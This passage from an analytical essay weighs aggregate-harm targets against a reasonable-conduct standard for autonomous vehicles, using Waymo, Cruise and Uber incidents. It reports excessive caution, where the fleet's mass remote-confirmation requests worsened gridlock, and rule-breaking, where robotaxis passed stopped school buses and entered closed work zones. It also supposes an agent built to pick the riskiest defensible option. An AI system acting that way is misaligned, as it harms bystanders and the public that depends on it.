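This problem became a public dispute in January 2026, after a Waymo car hit a nine-year-old girl near an elementary school in Santa Monica, California. The NTSB's *Automated Driving System-Equipped Vehicle Collision with Student Pedestrian* (2026), a preliminary account by the federal accident investigators, describes the video. At about half past eight on a school morning, the Waymo had dropped off a passenger in front of the school and turned left into 24th Street. The girl got out of the last of five cars queuing in the opposite lane and ran across the road behind a large SUV. The Waymo, travelling at 17 miles per hour, braked but hit her with its front right corner. She had minor injuries and walked to the kerb.

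Waymo's *A commitment to transparency and road safety* (2026) presented the crash as evidence that the company's cars are safe. Waymo says the car detected the girl as soon as she began to emerge and slowed to under 6 miles per hour before hitting her. Using a model, it estimated that a fully attentive human driver would have hit her at about 14 miles per hour. The NTSB's account gives no impact speed, so both figures come only from Waymo so far.

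Koopman (2026), in *Is a Robotaxi Crash Really "Unavoidable"?*, answered that Waymo had left out the most important part of careful driving. He argued that a child running out between cars at drop-off time is ordinary near a school, and that a careful driver would have allowed for it before she appeared. Waymo's model measures only how the driver reacts once she is visible. Koopman raised the same objection when Zoox, another robotaxi company, called a collision with an opening car door unavoidable. A careful driver who sees that someone has just parked might slow down or move over before the door opens.

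Waymo's own figures imply that the car would have stopped before reaching the girl if it had been going 15 miles per hour when she appeared and had reacted just as quickly and braked just as hard. Braking distance grows with the square of speed. Slowing from 17 miles per hour to 6 takes a distance proportional to 17² − 6², or 253, while stopping completely from 15 takes a distance proportional to 15², or 225.

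An attentive human driver who took a second to react and braked as hard as the UN model assumes would have avoided the collision by starting at 13 miles per hour instead of 17.

| Driver | Speed when the girl appears | Speed at impact |
|---|---|---|
| Waymo's car | 17 mph | Under 6 mph, by Waymo's account |
| Attentive human | 17 mph | About 14 mph, by Waymo's model |
| Waymo's car, slightly slower | 15 mph | No collision, by the estimate above |
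| Attentive human, slower | 13 mph | No collision, by the estimate above |

These estimates are rough because they assume steady braking and use rounded speeds. Under the same assumptions, Waymo's advantage over the attentive human is equivalent to reacting about 0.3 seconds sooner. The human could have more than made up for that by driving 4 miles per hour slower.

It is harder to say whether a careful driver would have been going that slowly. The Waymo was well below the 25-mile-per-hour speed limit at the point of impact, but a 15-mile-per-hour school zone had ended only about 40 feet earlier, which a car going 17 miles per hour covers in 1.6 seconds. The Waymo may have been going 17 because its software had slowed for the school, or because it was still picking up speed after the turn.

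The federal road safety regulator, NHTSA, is investigating that question. According to *Waymo AV striking a child in the area of a school* (2026), the document that opened the investigation, officials will examine whether the car exercised appropriate caution near a school at drop-off time, with children nearby, and how Waymo intends its cars to behave around schools. The answers could support a finding of breach even if every figure in Waymo's statement is correct.

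The verdict therefore depends on when the comparison starts. The Waymo did better than a careful human if it starts when the girl becomes visible, but may have done worse if it starts when the car turns into a street full of parents and children. A reviewer could also go back to the choice of route. Koopman suggests that Waymo arguably should have avoided school drop-offs because its cars had already had trouble with school buses.

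A sensible place to start is the first moment when a careful practitioner, knowing what the agent could have known, might have acted differently. In Santa Monica that was before the girl appeared, since the school, the queue and the time of day were all apparent. Waymo's model is still useful for judging whether the car reacted quickly enough, but it cannot show whether the car was driving carefully. Careful driving is what matters under Koopman and Widen's *A Reasonable Driver Standard for Automated Vehicle Safety* (2023), which proposes basing liability on a comparison of each crash with a reasonable driver's behaviour.

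### Judging without hindsight

Starting the comparison earlier also risks hindsight bias. Once reviewers know that a child ran out, any speed that led to a collision can seem too fast.

English judges have long warned against judging a decision by what was learned later. In *Roe v Minister of Health* (1954), two patients were paralysed after spinal anaesthetics in 1947. The court accepted that disinfectant had seeped into the glass ampoules through invisible cracks, a danger doctors did not know about at the time. Lord Denning refused to "look at the 1947 accident with 1954 spectacles", and the patients lost.

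Experts find it hard to judge a decision without being influenced by its outcome. In *Effect of Outcome on Physician Judgments of Appropriateness of Care* (1991), Robert Caplan, Karen Posner and Frederick Cheney asked 112 anaesthetists to judge the care in 21 cases that had ended badly. Each case had two versions, which differed only in whether the injury was temporary or permanent. Changing a temporary injury to a permanent one lowered the share of "appropriate" ratings by 31 percentage points.

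Changing Lanes' *Better Than Whom?* (2026), a newsletter essay by a supporter of automated driving, applies this worry to robotaxis. The essay warns that if reviewers decide what was reasonable only after a crash, they can always find that the car should have been more careful. But it rejects this hindsight defence in the Santa Monica case, because a school at drop-off time, with a crossing guard and children on the pavements, is a warning that any experienced driver would recognise beforehand.

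Reviewers can reduce hindsight bias by hiding the outcome. For Santa Monica, they could stop the video just before the girl appears, mix it with similar clips in which nobody runs out, and ask experienced drivers what speed they would choose. If nearly all of them chose 12 miles per hour or less, the Waymo's speed of 17 would look careless. If many chose 17, the collision would look more like bad luck. The same method works for a doctor's notes or a log of an office agent's actions, as long as the reviewers see the record only up to the decision.

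Some disagreement will remain. Changing Lanes points out that two professional drivers may behave differently around schools and parked cars without either being wrong. Suppose seven of ten experts would have slowed to 12 and three would have kept to 17. A majority vote would make 17 a breach. The three might be enough to clear it under *Bolam*, but under *Bolitho* they would first have to give a good reason. A regulator has to choose one of these rules before the review starts, or the choice may depend on how badly the girl was hurt.

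Clear rules can settle some cases in advance. Changing Lanes proposes requiring extra caution where the danger is obvious, such as in school zones and roadworks, and making companies disclose what the car perceived and did in other incidents. Rules can cover only part of a careful driver's judgement, because the rest is hard to write down.

### Reviewing a sample of decisions

Reviewers can judge one decision in detail, but not every decision of an agent that makes a million a day. If they review a sample instead, the breach rate they report is uncertain in the same way as a crash rate.

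By the 3/n rule, finding no breach in 3,000 randomly chosen decisions shows only that the breach rate is below about one in 1,000. At a million decisions a day, there could still be almost 1,000 breaches. Finding a single breach raises the limit to about one in 630. To lower the limit to one in 100,000, reviewers would have to examine 300,000 decisions without finding a breach. At five minutes each, that is 25,000 hours, or about 14 years for one full-time reviewer.

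Reviewers also make mistakes, which matter more when breaches are rare. If they miss half of all breaches, finding none in 3,000 decisions shows only that the true rate is below about one in 500. If they wrongly condemn one good decision in 200, they will report about 15 breaches in 3,000 decisions by a perfect agent. An agent that breached the standard once in 1,000 decisions would add only about three more. A second review of every reported breach would remove many false alarms but would not find the breaches the first reviewers missed.

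A random sample may also contain too few dangerous situations. If one decision in 100 takes place near a school, a sample of 3,000 will include about 30 of them. Even if reviewers find no breach among those 30, the breach rate near schools could be nearly 10%. Reviewers can deliberately examine more decisions from such places, but if they also want an overall rate, they have to weight the results by how often each situation arises.

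The rate also depends on what counts as a decision. A car adjusts its speed and steering many times a second. If it drives past a school too fast for ten seconds, a reviewer could record one breach in one drive or 100 breaches in 100 adjustments. If a regulator set the limit at one breach in 1,000 decisions, a company could divide good driving into tiny decisions and count each bad episode only once, so almost any car would pass. The regulator therefore has to define the unit as well as the limit, for example by treating each drive past a school as one decision.

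## When do the two tests give opposite verdicts?

Suppose the people who do a certain job cause 100 serious harms in every million decisions, 60 through carelessness and 40 despite taking proper care. If they were never careless, they would cause about 40. Any one of three AI agents could replace them.

In this example, people cause 100 serious harms per million decisions. Agent A causes 30, but 20 of those come from errors that no careful professional would make. Agent B never breaches the conduct standard, but it always picks the most harmful option that a careful professional could defend, and it causes 110. Agent C causes 50, but it is so cheap that its owners use it for ten million decisions where people would have made one million.

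| | Serious harms per million decisions | Decisions | Total serious harms | Aggregate target | Conduct standard |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Humans | 100 | 1 million | 100 | The benchmark | 60 harms come from breaches |
| Agent A | 30 | 1 million | 30 | Passes | Fails |
| Agent B | 110 | 1 million | 110 | Fails | Passes |
| Agent C | 50 | 10 million | 500 | Passes on the rate, fails on the total | Same verdict at any volume |

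Agent A causes 30 harms, while even humans who are never careless cause 40, so an official who compares totals would license it. A reviewer who reads through its decisions would agree with the official on all the facts, but would focus on the 20 serious harms that any careful professional would have avoided.

Agent B can follow professional standards perfectly and still do more harm than people who are sometimes careless. Suppose that each decision offers two defensible options, one that causes 30 serious harms per million decisions and one that causes 110. Careful professionals choose the safer option seven times out of eight, so they cause 7/8 × 30 + 1/8 × 110 = 40 serious harms per million decisions. Agent B chooses the riskier option every time, so it causes 110. No single choice is a breach, because some careful professionals choose the same way. An agent could end up like this if its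 makers trained it to save as much time or money as its reviewers would allow.

Agent C meets the aggregate target if the target limits the rate of harm, but not if it limits the total. Which limit matters depends on whether people would otherwise have made the other nine million decisions. If so, C prevents 500 of the 1,000 harms people would have caused, and if not, it adds 400.

### Does passing one test guarantee passing the other?

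An agent that causes no more harm than the reference human in every type of case cannot cause more harm overall. In the earlier notation, where w(x) is the share of cases of type x, suppose that

A(x) ≤ R(x) for every x

A share is never negative, so multiplying both sides by w(x) preserves the inequality. Adding the results for all types of case gives

Σ w(x) · A(x) ≤ Σ w(x) · R(x)

The result holds whatever share of cases each type makes up. A company could move such an agent from Phoenix to San Francisco and keep the guarantee, as long as the harm within each type of case stayed the same. A positive risk balance requires strictly less harm, which follows if the agent is also better in at least one type of case that occurs.

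The converse is false, as the earlier fog example shows. The agent was ten times as dangerous as humans in fog, but it had fewer fatal crashes in total because only 1% of the distance was foggy. If more than one kilometre in 19 had been foggy, it would have had more fatal crashes than humans.

Taking only defensible actions does not guarantee lower total harm either. Some actions in C(x), the set of defensible actions, may cause more harm than the reference human does on average, and Agent B always picked one of those. To infer lower total harm from good conduct, someone would also have to show that even the most harmful action in C(x) causes no more harm than R(x). That seems likely in work where carelessness causes most of the harm, but it needs to be checked for each job.

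An agent can cause less harm than humans in every type of case and still breach the conduct standard. A car with very fast reactions might roll through every stop sign and still hit fewer people than human drivers do at every kind of junction. It would have a positive risk balance in any city while breaching the conduct standard at every stop sign.

The two claims also differ in how much evidence it takes to refute them. One breach disproves the claim that an agent never breaches the standard, but disproving the claim that it causes less harm on average takes more than one bad case, unless the harm in that case outweighs everything the agent has prevented. If a regulator tolerates a small breach rate, one breach is no longer enough to show that the agent has failed, and reviewers have to go back to sampling.

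### Why do the verdicts differ?

Some errors AI agents make are unlike the ones people usually make. In 2026 Waymo recalled its cars because their software could, according to NHTSA, slow for standing water on higher-speed roads and then drive into it. NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E026* describes an empty Waymo that came to an impassable flooded stretch of a 40-mile-per-hour road on 20 April. People drive into floods too, but a careful driver who had already braked for deep water would stay out of it. If such errors are rare, they add little to total harm, but each one still breaches the standard of professional conduct.

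Conversely, too much caution can increase total harm even when every decision is defensible. On 20 December 2025, a substation fire cut power to nearly a third of San Francisco, and traffic signals went dark. The AI Incident Database, a public catalogue of harms involving AI, records that Waymo's cars sent so many confirmation requests to remote staff that the delays added to the gridlock. City officials ordered the fleet off the road. Pausing for a second opinion at a dead traffic signal is arguably careful driving, but a whole fleet doing so at once can block a city. San Francisco's transport agency, the SFMTA, cited reports of three events that day and afterwards in which automated vehicles directly affected the fire department's response. None of this would raise a crash rate, because stationary cars seldom hit anyone.

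An agent can also cause harm by doing nothing. If a car fails to move out of an ambulance's way and the patient dies, the death does not appear in the crash statistics. It is also hard to establish that the delay caused the death. In August 2023, early reports blamed a Cruise robotaxi for delaying an ambulance whose patient later died. According to the AI Incident Database, later reports cleared Cruise of fault.

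Volume matters in real cases as well as in the imagined case of Agent C. The Los Angeles Times article *California DMV bars Waymo from driving on freeways* (2026) reports that accidents involving Waymo's cars in Los Angeles tripled in a year as the company added cars, while its crash rate per million miles was falling. Philip Koopman, in *How Safe Is Really “Safe Enough” for Autonomous Vehicles?*, argues that cheap robotaxi rides could increase total road deaths even if the cars are moderately safer than human drivers, because people would travel more. He would rather count deaths per capita than per mile.

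By Waymo's figures, its robotaxis have 82% fewer injury crashes per mile than human drivers, so they would have to drive more than five times as many miles as the drivers they replaced before total injury crashes rose. Waymo's cars drive nearly half their California miles without a passenger, so tripling passenger travel would be roughly enough to reach that mileage. For an agent only 10% safer than humans, an 11% increase in miles would cancel the reduction in crashes.

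Finally, harm can fall mostly on one group or in one situation, and shared software is one cause of this. Koopman imagines that automated cars replace every human driver in the United States and cut road deaths from about 40,000 a year to 10,000, but that every victim is a child in a school-zone crosswalk, hit by a speeding car that has run a red light. He does not expect this to happen, but uses it to show that a fall in total deaths would not be enough to make the technology acceptable. Koopman and Widen (2024), in *Breaking the Tyranny of Net Risk Metrics for Automated Vehicle Safety*, quote another researcher's less extreme example of a technology that saves 1,000 car occupants but kills 100 more pedestrians.

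### Waymo and stopped school buses

American drivers generally have to stop for a school bus with flashing red lights and an extended stop arm, and stay stopped while children get on or off. On 22 September 2025, a Waymo in Atlanta approached such a bus from a side street. According to NHTSA's *Waymo AV drives around a stopped school bus* (2025), the car stopped, then drove round the front of the bus, near the children getting off, and past the stop arm on the other side. NHTSA opened an investigation on 17 October. Waymo's cars were driving about two million miles a week by then, so the agency thought similar incidents had probably happened before.

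Cameras on Austin's school buses were already recording Waymo cars that passed the buses illegally. Austin ISD's *Continuing Violations of Texas Transportation Code § 545.066 and Austin City Code* (2025), a letter from the district's lawyers to Waymo dated 20 November, counts 19 violations since the start of the school year, about 1.5 a week. In one, the car drove on while a student who had just crossed in front of it was still in the road. The district demanded that Waymo keep its cars off the road while school buses were running. Waymo refused, according to CBS News' *NTSB opens investigation into Waymo robotaxis for improperly passing school buses*.

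Waymo explained the fault in NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E084* (2025). The company had designed its software to avoid holding up buses and other priority vehicles. In August 2025, a new release changed how the software predicted other road users' behavior. A car waiting for a school bus could then wrongly calculate that it was in the bus's way and drive on to clear the road. Waymo installed a fix between 5 and 17 November and filed a recall of 3,067 vehicles on 10 December. It knew of 12 traffic citations linked to the fault and no collisions.

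Five of the 19 violations in Austin came after 5 November, when Waymo wrote to reassure the district about its updates, although some cars did not get the fix until the 17th. *Schools Flag Safety Incidents As Driverless Cars Enter More Cities* (Blad, 2026) reports that by late January 2026 Austin had counted 23 violations and Atlanta nine. In November 2026, NHTSA opened a further inquiry into 2,895 vehicles to determine whether the fix was adequate. Most of the incidents the agency had identified happened after Waymo said the fix was complete, according to Claims Journal's *US Opens Probe into Waymo Vehicles Over School Bus Safety Violations* (2026). NHTSA is keeping the total confidential, and Waymo says it has had no citations since March, according to Bot Mutiny's *NHTSA Says Most Waymo School Bus Incidents It Counted Came After the Software Fix* (2026).

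Waymo defended itself by citing totals. Its chief safety officer told CBS News that none of the incidents had involved a collision and that the cars' performance around school buses was "superior to human drivers". He pointed out that human drivers in Austin had been committing more than 10,000 of these violations a year.

Those numbers do not show that Waymo's cars were better than human drivers at stopping for buses. At 1.5 violations a week, they would have committed about 54 in a 36-week school year, roughly one for every 185 human violations. Waymo's cars did better per encounter only if Austin's buses met fewer than 185 human-driven vehicles for every Waymo, and nobody can check the claim without knowing that ratio. Waymo has a stronger case on harm, since it had recorded no collisions and its cars injure far fewer pedestrians per mile than human drivers do.

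A careful driver would have waited until the bus folded in its stop arm. The rule exists because children cross in front of the bus where drivers can't see them, so passing a stopped bus is a breach even when the road turns out to be empty. These cases are easier to judge than the Santa Monica collision, where experts could reasonably disagree about the right speed.

The verdict can depend heavily on which human driver is used for comparison. NTSB's *Automated Driving System-Equipped Vehicle Passed School Bus Loading Student Passengers* (2026) describes an incident in Austin on 12 January 2026 in which a Waymo was the first vehicle to stop for a school bus. After three other vehicles passed the bus, the Waymo sent a query to a remote assistant in Michigan about whether this was a school bus with active signals, and a fourth vehicle went by. The assistant wrongly answered "No", and the Waymo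 drove past with the stop arms still extended, followed by the car behind it. An average driver would have done no better, but a careful driver who could see the lights flashing would have stayed stopped, even if told they were off. The assistant's mistake doesn't excuse the Waymo, because Waymo made remote advice part of how its cars decide.

Waymo's actions suggest that it did not consider the totals enough to judge its cars by. Its safety board looked at how often human drivers pass school buses and still chose a recall. In Bloomberg Government's *Waymo Plans Software Recall to Address Bus Incidents* (2025), the company acknowledges a problem with its cars' behaviour in the same sentence where it claims twelve times fewer pedestrian injury crashes than human drivers.

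### Construction zones and the freeway ban

In 2026 Waymo's cars also began driving into closed construction zones on freeways. NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E035* (2026) lists 13 such cases on three days. In Phoenix, one car on 11 April and five on 19 April passed ramp-closure signs and drove into planned construction zones. On 18 May, seven cars in the San Francisco Bay Area drove between the cones that marked a closed lane. Waymo restricted freeway driving after each group of incidents, and in June it decided to recall 3,871 vehicles. It began to resume freeway driving on 25 June and finished updating the software on 29 June.

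The recall report gives two causes: the software sometimes failed to recognise a construction zone, and sometimes gave too much priority to avoiding other hazards on the freeway. A passenger in one of the May incidents told CBS News (*California DMV blocks Waymo robotaxis from freeways after construction zone incidents*) that he saw construction signs, flashing lights and police in the distance, and that the car sped up.

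The problem continued after the fix. Potter (2026) reports in *Waymo Is Banned From California Freeways After A Series Of Incidents* that three Waymos entered a closed section of US Route 101 near Burlingame on 5 November. The next day, another tried to pass highway patrol cars that were deliberately slowing traffic on Interstate 280, and an officer swerved in front of it to hold it back. On 11 November, California's Department of Motor Vehicles (DMV) barred Waymo from the state's freeways, calling its cars an "imminent hazard to public safety". Waymo then paused freeway rides in its other markets too. Waymo said that there had been no injuries on Route 101 and no collision.

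News reports of the ban, such as Scripps News' *Waymo pauses all US freeway operations of its self-driving cars*, also mentioned Waymo's claim of 95% fewer crashes with serious injuries. That figure doesn't measure safety on freeways, because Waymo excludes them from the comparison. Its freeway service began only in 2025, and serious crashes are rare, so it may take a long time to collect enough data to tell whether the cars have a positive risk balance there or are worse than human drivers.

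We can judge the incidents without that record. A careful driver does not take a closed ramp or drive between cones into a closed lane. Swerving through the cones to avoid an immediate crash might be defensible, but Waymo itself described its software's priorities as inappropriate. A driver who entered a work zone by mistake would slow right down and look for a way out, because people may be standing in the road. Waymo's recall covers driving through the zones "at speed", and its remedy includes slowing down wherever the software detects that the car may be in a work zone.

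Road workers bear much of the added risk but get little of the benefit if the cars are safer elsewhere on the freeway. The DMV's condition for lifting the ban is also about conduct. Waymo has to show that its cars can detect and respond to construction zones, emergency vehicles and other road situations. A low overall crash rate would not be enough by itself.

### Getting in the way of emergency services

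San Francisco firefighters began reporting problems with robotaxis well before the power cut. By August 2023, the city's fire department had written about 55 "Unusual Occurrence" reports about automated vehicles entering fire and emergency scenes, most of them since May, according to Mission Local (2023). The reports involved these cars so often that in June the department renamed the form "Autonomous Vehicle Incident". Incidents later fell, but *Driverless car chaos in SF is on the decline* attributes most of the drop to Cruise taking its cars off the road. Fewer cars would cause fewer obstructions even if the software had not improved.

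The problem had become national by 2026. On 8 July, NHTSA (2026) wrote to developers of driverless cars that it had found "a clear pattern" of interference with police and other first responders. Cars had driven into active emergency scenes, blocked ambulances and firefighters, and failed to respond to flares, smoke and flashing lights. The agency rejected the idea that emergency scenes were rare "edge cases". It called for an immediate fix, said it would arrange meetings by the end of the month, and threatened enforcement against developers who did not address significant safety concerns. Axios' *Waymo called on the carpet for emergency scene responses* (2026) reports that the letter was plainly aimed at Waymo, which then operated driverless cars in 11 American cities.

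Crash totals miss most of this. Streetsblog USA points out that the Insurance Institute's finding of 68% fewer police-reportable crashes excludes cases where a car blocks a fire engine without touching it. A full measure of harm would include what happened to the patient or the burning building because help came late.

Even so, counting those delays might not change the overall verdict. Over 271 million miles, Waymo's cars had more than 50 fewer serious crashes than human drivers would have had, so the delays would have to cause more than 50 equally serious harms over that distance to cancel the benefit. That seems unlikely from the incidents reported so far, although investigators can rarely tell how a two-minute delay affected a patient. Human drivers also block ambulances, and a fair comparison would subtract the harm they cause by doing so.

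The conduct standard gives a clearer answer. A careful driver pulls over when an ambulance approaches and obeys an officer who waves traffic away. NHTSA made this comparison, noting that human drivers who impede emergency workers face fines and even jail. Drivers sometimes freeze or misread an officer's signals, but they can usually correct the mistake when someone shouts at them. An empty car may need a remote operator or a firefighter to move it. In an interview for Stillman's *US aims to set guardrails for autonomous vehicle behavior*, Jonathan Morrison, who runs NHTSA, said of emergency crews that "they're not bringing extra people to drive the vehicle off". The article also describes the agency's plan to test how automated cars behave.

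### Cruise and the dragged pedestrian

The robotaxi that pulled over with a pedestrian trapped underneath belonged to Cruise, a subsidiary of General Motors. The collision happened in San Francisco on 2 October 2023, and the car dragged the woman about 20 feet. On 24 October, California's DMV suspended Cruise's permits to test and run cars without a driver. It judged the cars unsafe for public roads and also accused Cruise of misrepresenting safety information, so the suspension was not based on the driving alone. Cruise soon stopped running its driverless cars nationwide and recalled 950 vehicles to change how they behaved after a crash.

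Cruise had driven too few miles at that stage for its totals to show much. Koopman and Widen estimated that robotaxi companies were each claiming perhaps one to three million driverless miles, while American drivers cause about one death per 74 million miles. In Waymo's comparison, human drivers have a crash with a serious injury or a death about once every 4.7 million miles. At that rate, they would have a 47% chance of at least one such crash over three million miles and a 53% chance of none. The dragging therefore did not prove that Cruise's cars were more dangerous than human drivers, and a clean record over the same distance would not have shown that they were safer.

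The case against the car's conduct does not depend on mileage. Moving out of the traffic lane after a crash is usually sensible because a stopped car can cause another crash, but it is not sensible until the driver knows where the pedestrian is.

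## Why judge an agent by its total harm?

When a regulator takes robotaxis off the road, most of their passengers still travel, many with a human driver. By Waymo's figures, human drivers in its cities have about 3.8 injury crashes per million miles, and its cars have about 0.7. If human drivers replaced robotaxis for a million miles, there would be about three more injury crashes. People who favour an aggregate target want officials to count those crashes, which someone reviewing the robotaxis' decisions would never see.

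### How much does delay cost?

Kalra and Groves (2017), in *RAND Model of Automated Vehicle Safety (MAVS)*, describe a simple model that estimates American road deaths each year with and without automated cars. The model doesn't predict any of its inputs, so the user chooses how fast travel grows, how much safer ordinary cars become, when automated cars arrive and how quickly people adopt them. The user also chooses how much extra travel automated cars cause, how safe they are at first and later, and whether older ones can be upgraded.

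*The Enemy of Good* (2017) used the model to run 500 scenarios comparing a policy of allowing automated cars once they are 10% safer than the average human driver with policies of waiting until they are 75% or 90% safer. Over 15 years, allowing the cars earlier saved more lives in nearly all conditions, according to Canadian Underwriter's *Introducing autonomous vehicles sooner could save “hundreds of thousands” of lives* (2017). In the long term, waiting never led to fewer deaths, and in some scenarios it led to more than half a million additional deaths.

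RAND's *Why Waiting for Perfect Autonomous Vehicles May Cost Lives* (2017) sets out two of these futures in detail.

| | Early launch | Late launch |
|---|---|---|
| Year of launch | 2020 | 2040 |
| Safety at launch, against the average human driver | 10% safer | Nearly perfect |
| Year the cars are about 90% safer | 2035 | 2040 |
| Year they drive 80% of all miles | 2060 | 2070 |
| Lives saved by 2070 | 1.1 million | 580,000 |

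Critics reply that the study assumes what it needs. It takes for granted that the cars are already safer at launch, and that driving on public roads makes them improve faster. A simplified version of the model shows how much depends on each assumption. The number of lives saved by 2070 is roughly

Σ D(t) · s(t) · e(t)

where D(t) is the number of people who would die in year t without automated cars, s(t) is the share of miles those cars drive, and e(t) is how much safer they are than humans, so that 0.9 means 90% safer. If D is 52,000 every year, and both adoption and safety rise in straight lines, the sum comes close to RAND's two totals. It can then show what happens when the assumptions change.

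| Scenario | Lives saved by 2070 |
|---|---|
| Early launch, as in RAND's example | 1.09 million |
| Early launch, but the cars take until 2040 to become 90% safer | 1.07 million |
| Early launch, but the cars never get beyond 10% safer | 125,000 |
| Early launch of cars twice as dangerous as humans, which become 90% safer by 2035 | 1.05 million |
| Late launch, as in RAND's example | 560,000 |

Most of the benefit comes from starting adoption 20 years sooner, so that many people already use the cars by the time they become very safe. Faster learning on the road adds little. The argument holds only if the early cars keep improving. If they stay only 10% safer than humans, while a stricter rule would have produced cars that are 90% safer, waiting saves far more lives.

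Safety at launch also makes little difference to the total. Cars that start out twice as dangerous as human drivers would cause about 11,000 extra deaths in their first eight years, but would later save far more lives than that. Kalra and Groves did not propose releasing such cars, and few people would buy one. Still, a total over fifty years gives hardly any reason to insist on a positive risk balance at launch. Anyone who insists on it, as the German Ethics Commission did, needs another reason, such as that it is wrong to kill people now to save others later.

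Public reaction is another reason to set a higher safety threshold. Kalra warned that a backlash against even a relatively safe car could halt the industry, which might lead to the most deaths of all. She thought the right threshold was probably between slightly better than average and nearly perfect. RAND disclosed that her spouse was president of Nuro, which develops automated vehicles, and stated that this did not influence the work.

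Adoption has been much slower than in the early scenario. By June 2026, all the miles Waymo's cars had ever driven without a human driver came to less than 0.01% of the miles Americans drive in a year. Rules requiring near-perfect safety can't explain much of this delay, since federal guidelines were voluntary when RAND published the study. A looser safety threshold might therefore bring adoption forward by much less than 20 years.

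The evidence that the cars are already safer has improved since the study. In July 2023, Koopman (2023) told a congressional committee that no independently vetted data showed automated driving improving safety, and he called lower death rates "an aspirational goal, not a certainty". The Insurance Institute has since found far fewer reportable crashes for Waymo, though not for other companies. A 10% reduction in deaths would be very hard to confirm, because a trial would need more than 40 billion miles of driving. So in practice, RAND's most permissive policy would admit cars that people only believed to be safer.

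Now that robotaxis have a real record, supporters of faster expansion compare them with medicines. The security expert Bruce Schneier, in *AI vs. Human Drivers*, quotes a neurosurgeon who argued in 2025 that researchers stop a trial early when a treatment works so well that withholding it would be unethical. Schneier contrasts this with a forthcoming book whose co-author objects that a drug trial with so many deaths would surely have stopped. That objection overlooks that researchers compare deaths among treated patients with deaths in a control group, so deaths alone do not end a trial. But unlike patients in a trial, a pedestrian crossing the street in front of a robotaxi has not agreed to take part.

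### Should a court look at the whole fleet?

The harm from delay bears on whether to license an agent. Mark Geistfeld, a law professor at New York University, argued in 2017 that courts should also use fleet data when someone sues over a crash. The same operating system drives every car in the fleet, and according to NYU Law's account of his work, the whole fleet benefits from what each car learns. The software's response follows from a design that its maker chose for every car, unlike a human driver's lapse, which involves one person at one moment. Geistfeld would therefore judge the design by the fleet's results, whatever the circumstances of the particular crash.

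A choice about braking shows why judging by total harm can make sense. Suppose a company can set its cars to brake at the faintest sign of a pedestrian, or only at a clear one. With the sensitive setting, the fleet injures 8 pedestrians a year, and 12 people are hurt when other drivers rear-end cars that braked unnecessarily. With the other setting, the figures are 20 and 5. Whichever setting the company chooses, some victims can prove that the alternative would have spared them. A court that hears one victim at a time cannot see that the sensitive setting injures 20 people in total, while the other injures 25.

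This is a good argument against asking only whether a car could have avoided a particular crash. It is weaker against a conduct standard, which may allow both settings if careful drivers differ about when to brake. The standard would rule out only a setting that no careful driver could defend, such as one that ignores a pedestrian in plain view.

Geistfeld's threshold requires testing before sale to show that the fleet is at least twice as safe as conventional vehicles. A maker that met this threshold would satisfy its legal duty to design the driving software with reasonable care. It would also have to warn buyers of the remaining crash risk, which it could do by disclosing the car's annual insurance premium. Insurers would base that premium on the fleet's record, so buyers could compare it with the cost of insuring an ordinary car.

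Waymo's overall record would meet the threshold, by both its own figures and the Insurance Institute's, but the Institute's figure for San Francisco alone, 35% fewer crashes, would not. Proof before sale is harder to get, because a company that measured safety by deaths would need to drive about 444 million miles without one. Families for Safe Streets, an American group founded by relatives of crash victims, wants a much stricter standard. Changing Lanes' *Ten Times Safer*, whose author contributed to the proposal, reports that the group would require cars to be ten times safer than humans on average and never worse than them in any operating environment. By Waymo's figures, its cars would meet the average requirement for crashes with serious injuries, but not for injury crashes in general.

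The premium protects buyers better than it protects anyone else. A pedestrian never sees it, and a robotaxi passenger has no reason to ask for it. Geistfeld partly addresses this by keeping manufacturers liable in negligence if they don't treat consumers and bystanders equally when designing the vehicle.

He also limits the protection to crashes of a fully functioning system. If the hardware fails or the software contains a programming error, the maker is strictly liable, which means the victim does not have to prove carelessness. That exception could be very large. When Waymo's cars drove past stopped school buses, a new software release had led them to miscalculate whether they were in the way. A victim's lawyer would call that a programming error. Waymo could answer that its software worked as designed and misjudged a difficult situation. A court would probably have to settle this by examining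 what the car did at the bus and what it should have done, so even with fleet data, the court would still have to judge the car's decision.

Shared software also gives a court a reason to take a single incident more seriously. If one Waymo passes a stopped school bus, every car running the same version may do it too, as Austin's schools found, whereas one taxi driver's mistake reveals little about other taxi drivers.

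### Who gets credit for the crashes that never happen?

Gerhard Wagner, a law professor in Berlin, offers another reason to look at the whole system. A machine prevents many accidents that humans would cause, but it also makes some errors that any human would avoid. If a court compares the machine with a human separately for each accident, it condemns the machine for those errors and gives it no credit for the accidents it prevented.

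Suppose human drivers injure 100 people over some distance. Over the same distance, a computer driver would spare 90 of them but injure 15 others whom a human would not have hit, for a total of 25. All 15 can show in court that a human driver would have done better. The 90 have no injury to sue over, and most will never know they were in danger.

Even so, the company may save money by preventing injuries. Suppose that 60 of the 100 injuries under human drivers resulted from carelessness, and that a taxi company had to pay for those 60 because it employed the drivers. After it switches to the computer, it pays for the 15 unusual injuries and perhaps some of the other 10. The prevented injuries don't count in any verdict, but the company no longer pays for them, so judging case by case still rewards it for switching.

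A carmaker is in a different position, because the driver's insurer usually pays when a human drives carelessly. When the car drives itself, the maker's bill can rise from almost nothing to the cost of 15 injuries, even though total injuries have fallen by three-quarters. Marchant and Bazzi, in *Autonomous Vehicles and Liability* (2020), expect the bill to be higher still, because an automated car can avoid more collisions than a human can. After almost any crash, a lawyer can therefore argue that the car should have avoided it, even if somebody else caused it. Marchant and Bazzi also expect juries to be harsh on unfamiliar technology, and they conclude that some public intervention is necessary to stop liability law from making the roads more dangerous. The maker could recover part of the cost by charging more for the car, since buyers would no longer need insurance against their own mistakes.

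One of Marchant and Bazzi's examples is a motorcyclist who hit a General Motors automated car in San Francisco in December 2017. The police blamed only him, but he sued, and the company settled for an undisclosed sum. Their other example is less clearly unfair to the technology. In March 2018, an Uber test car killed Elaine Herzberg as she pushed a bicycle across an unlit road in Tempe, Arizona. Marchant and Bazzi think a human driver would probably have hit her too. But the car's laser sensor reportedly detected her six seconds before the crash, in time to stop, and Uber had disabled the automatic braking. A careful driver with that sensor's information would have braked, so it matters little that an ordinary driver might not have seen her.

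Courts may also handle strange errors better than Wagner's argument implies. Casey (2019), in *Robot Ipsa Loquitur*, argues that they can use *res ipsa loquitur*, an old rule of negligence law that lets them infer carelessness from the accident itself when nobody can identify its exact cause. If a robotaxi drove into deep water that it had already slowed down for, an injured passenger would not have to find the faulty line of code.

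### Should humans have to match the machine?

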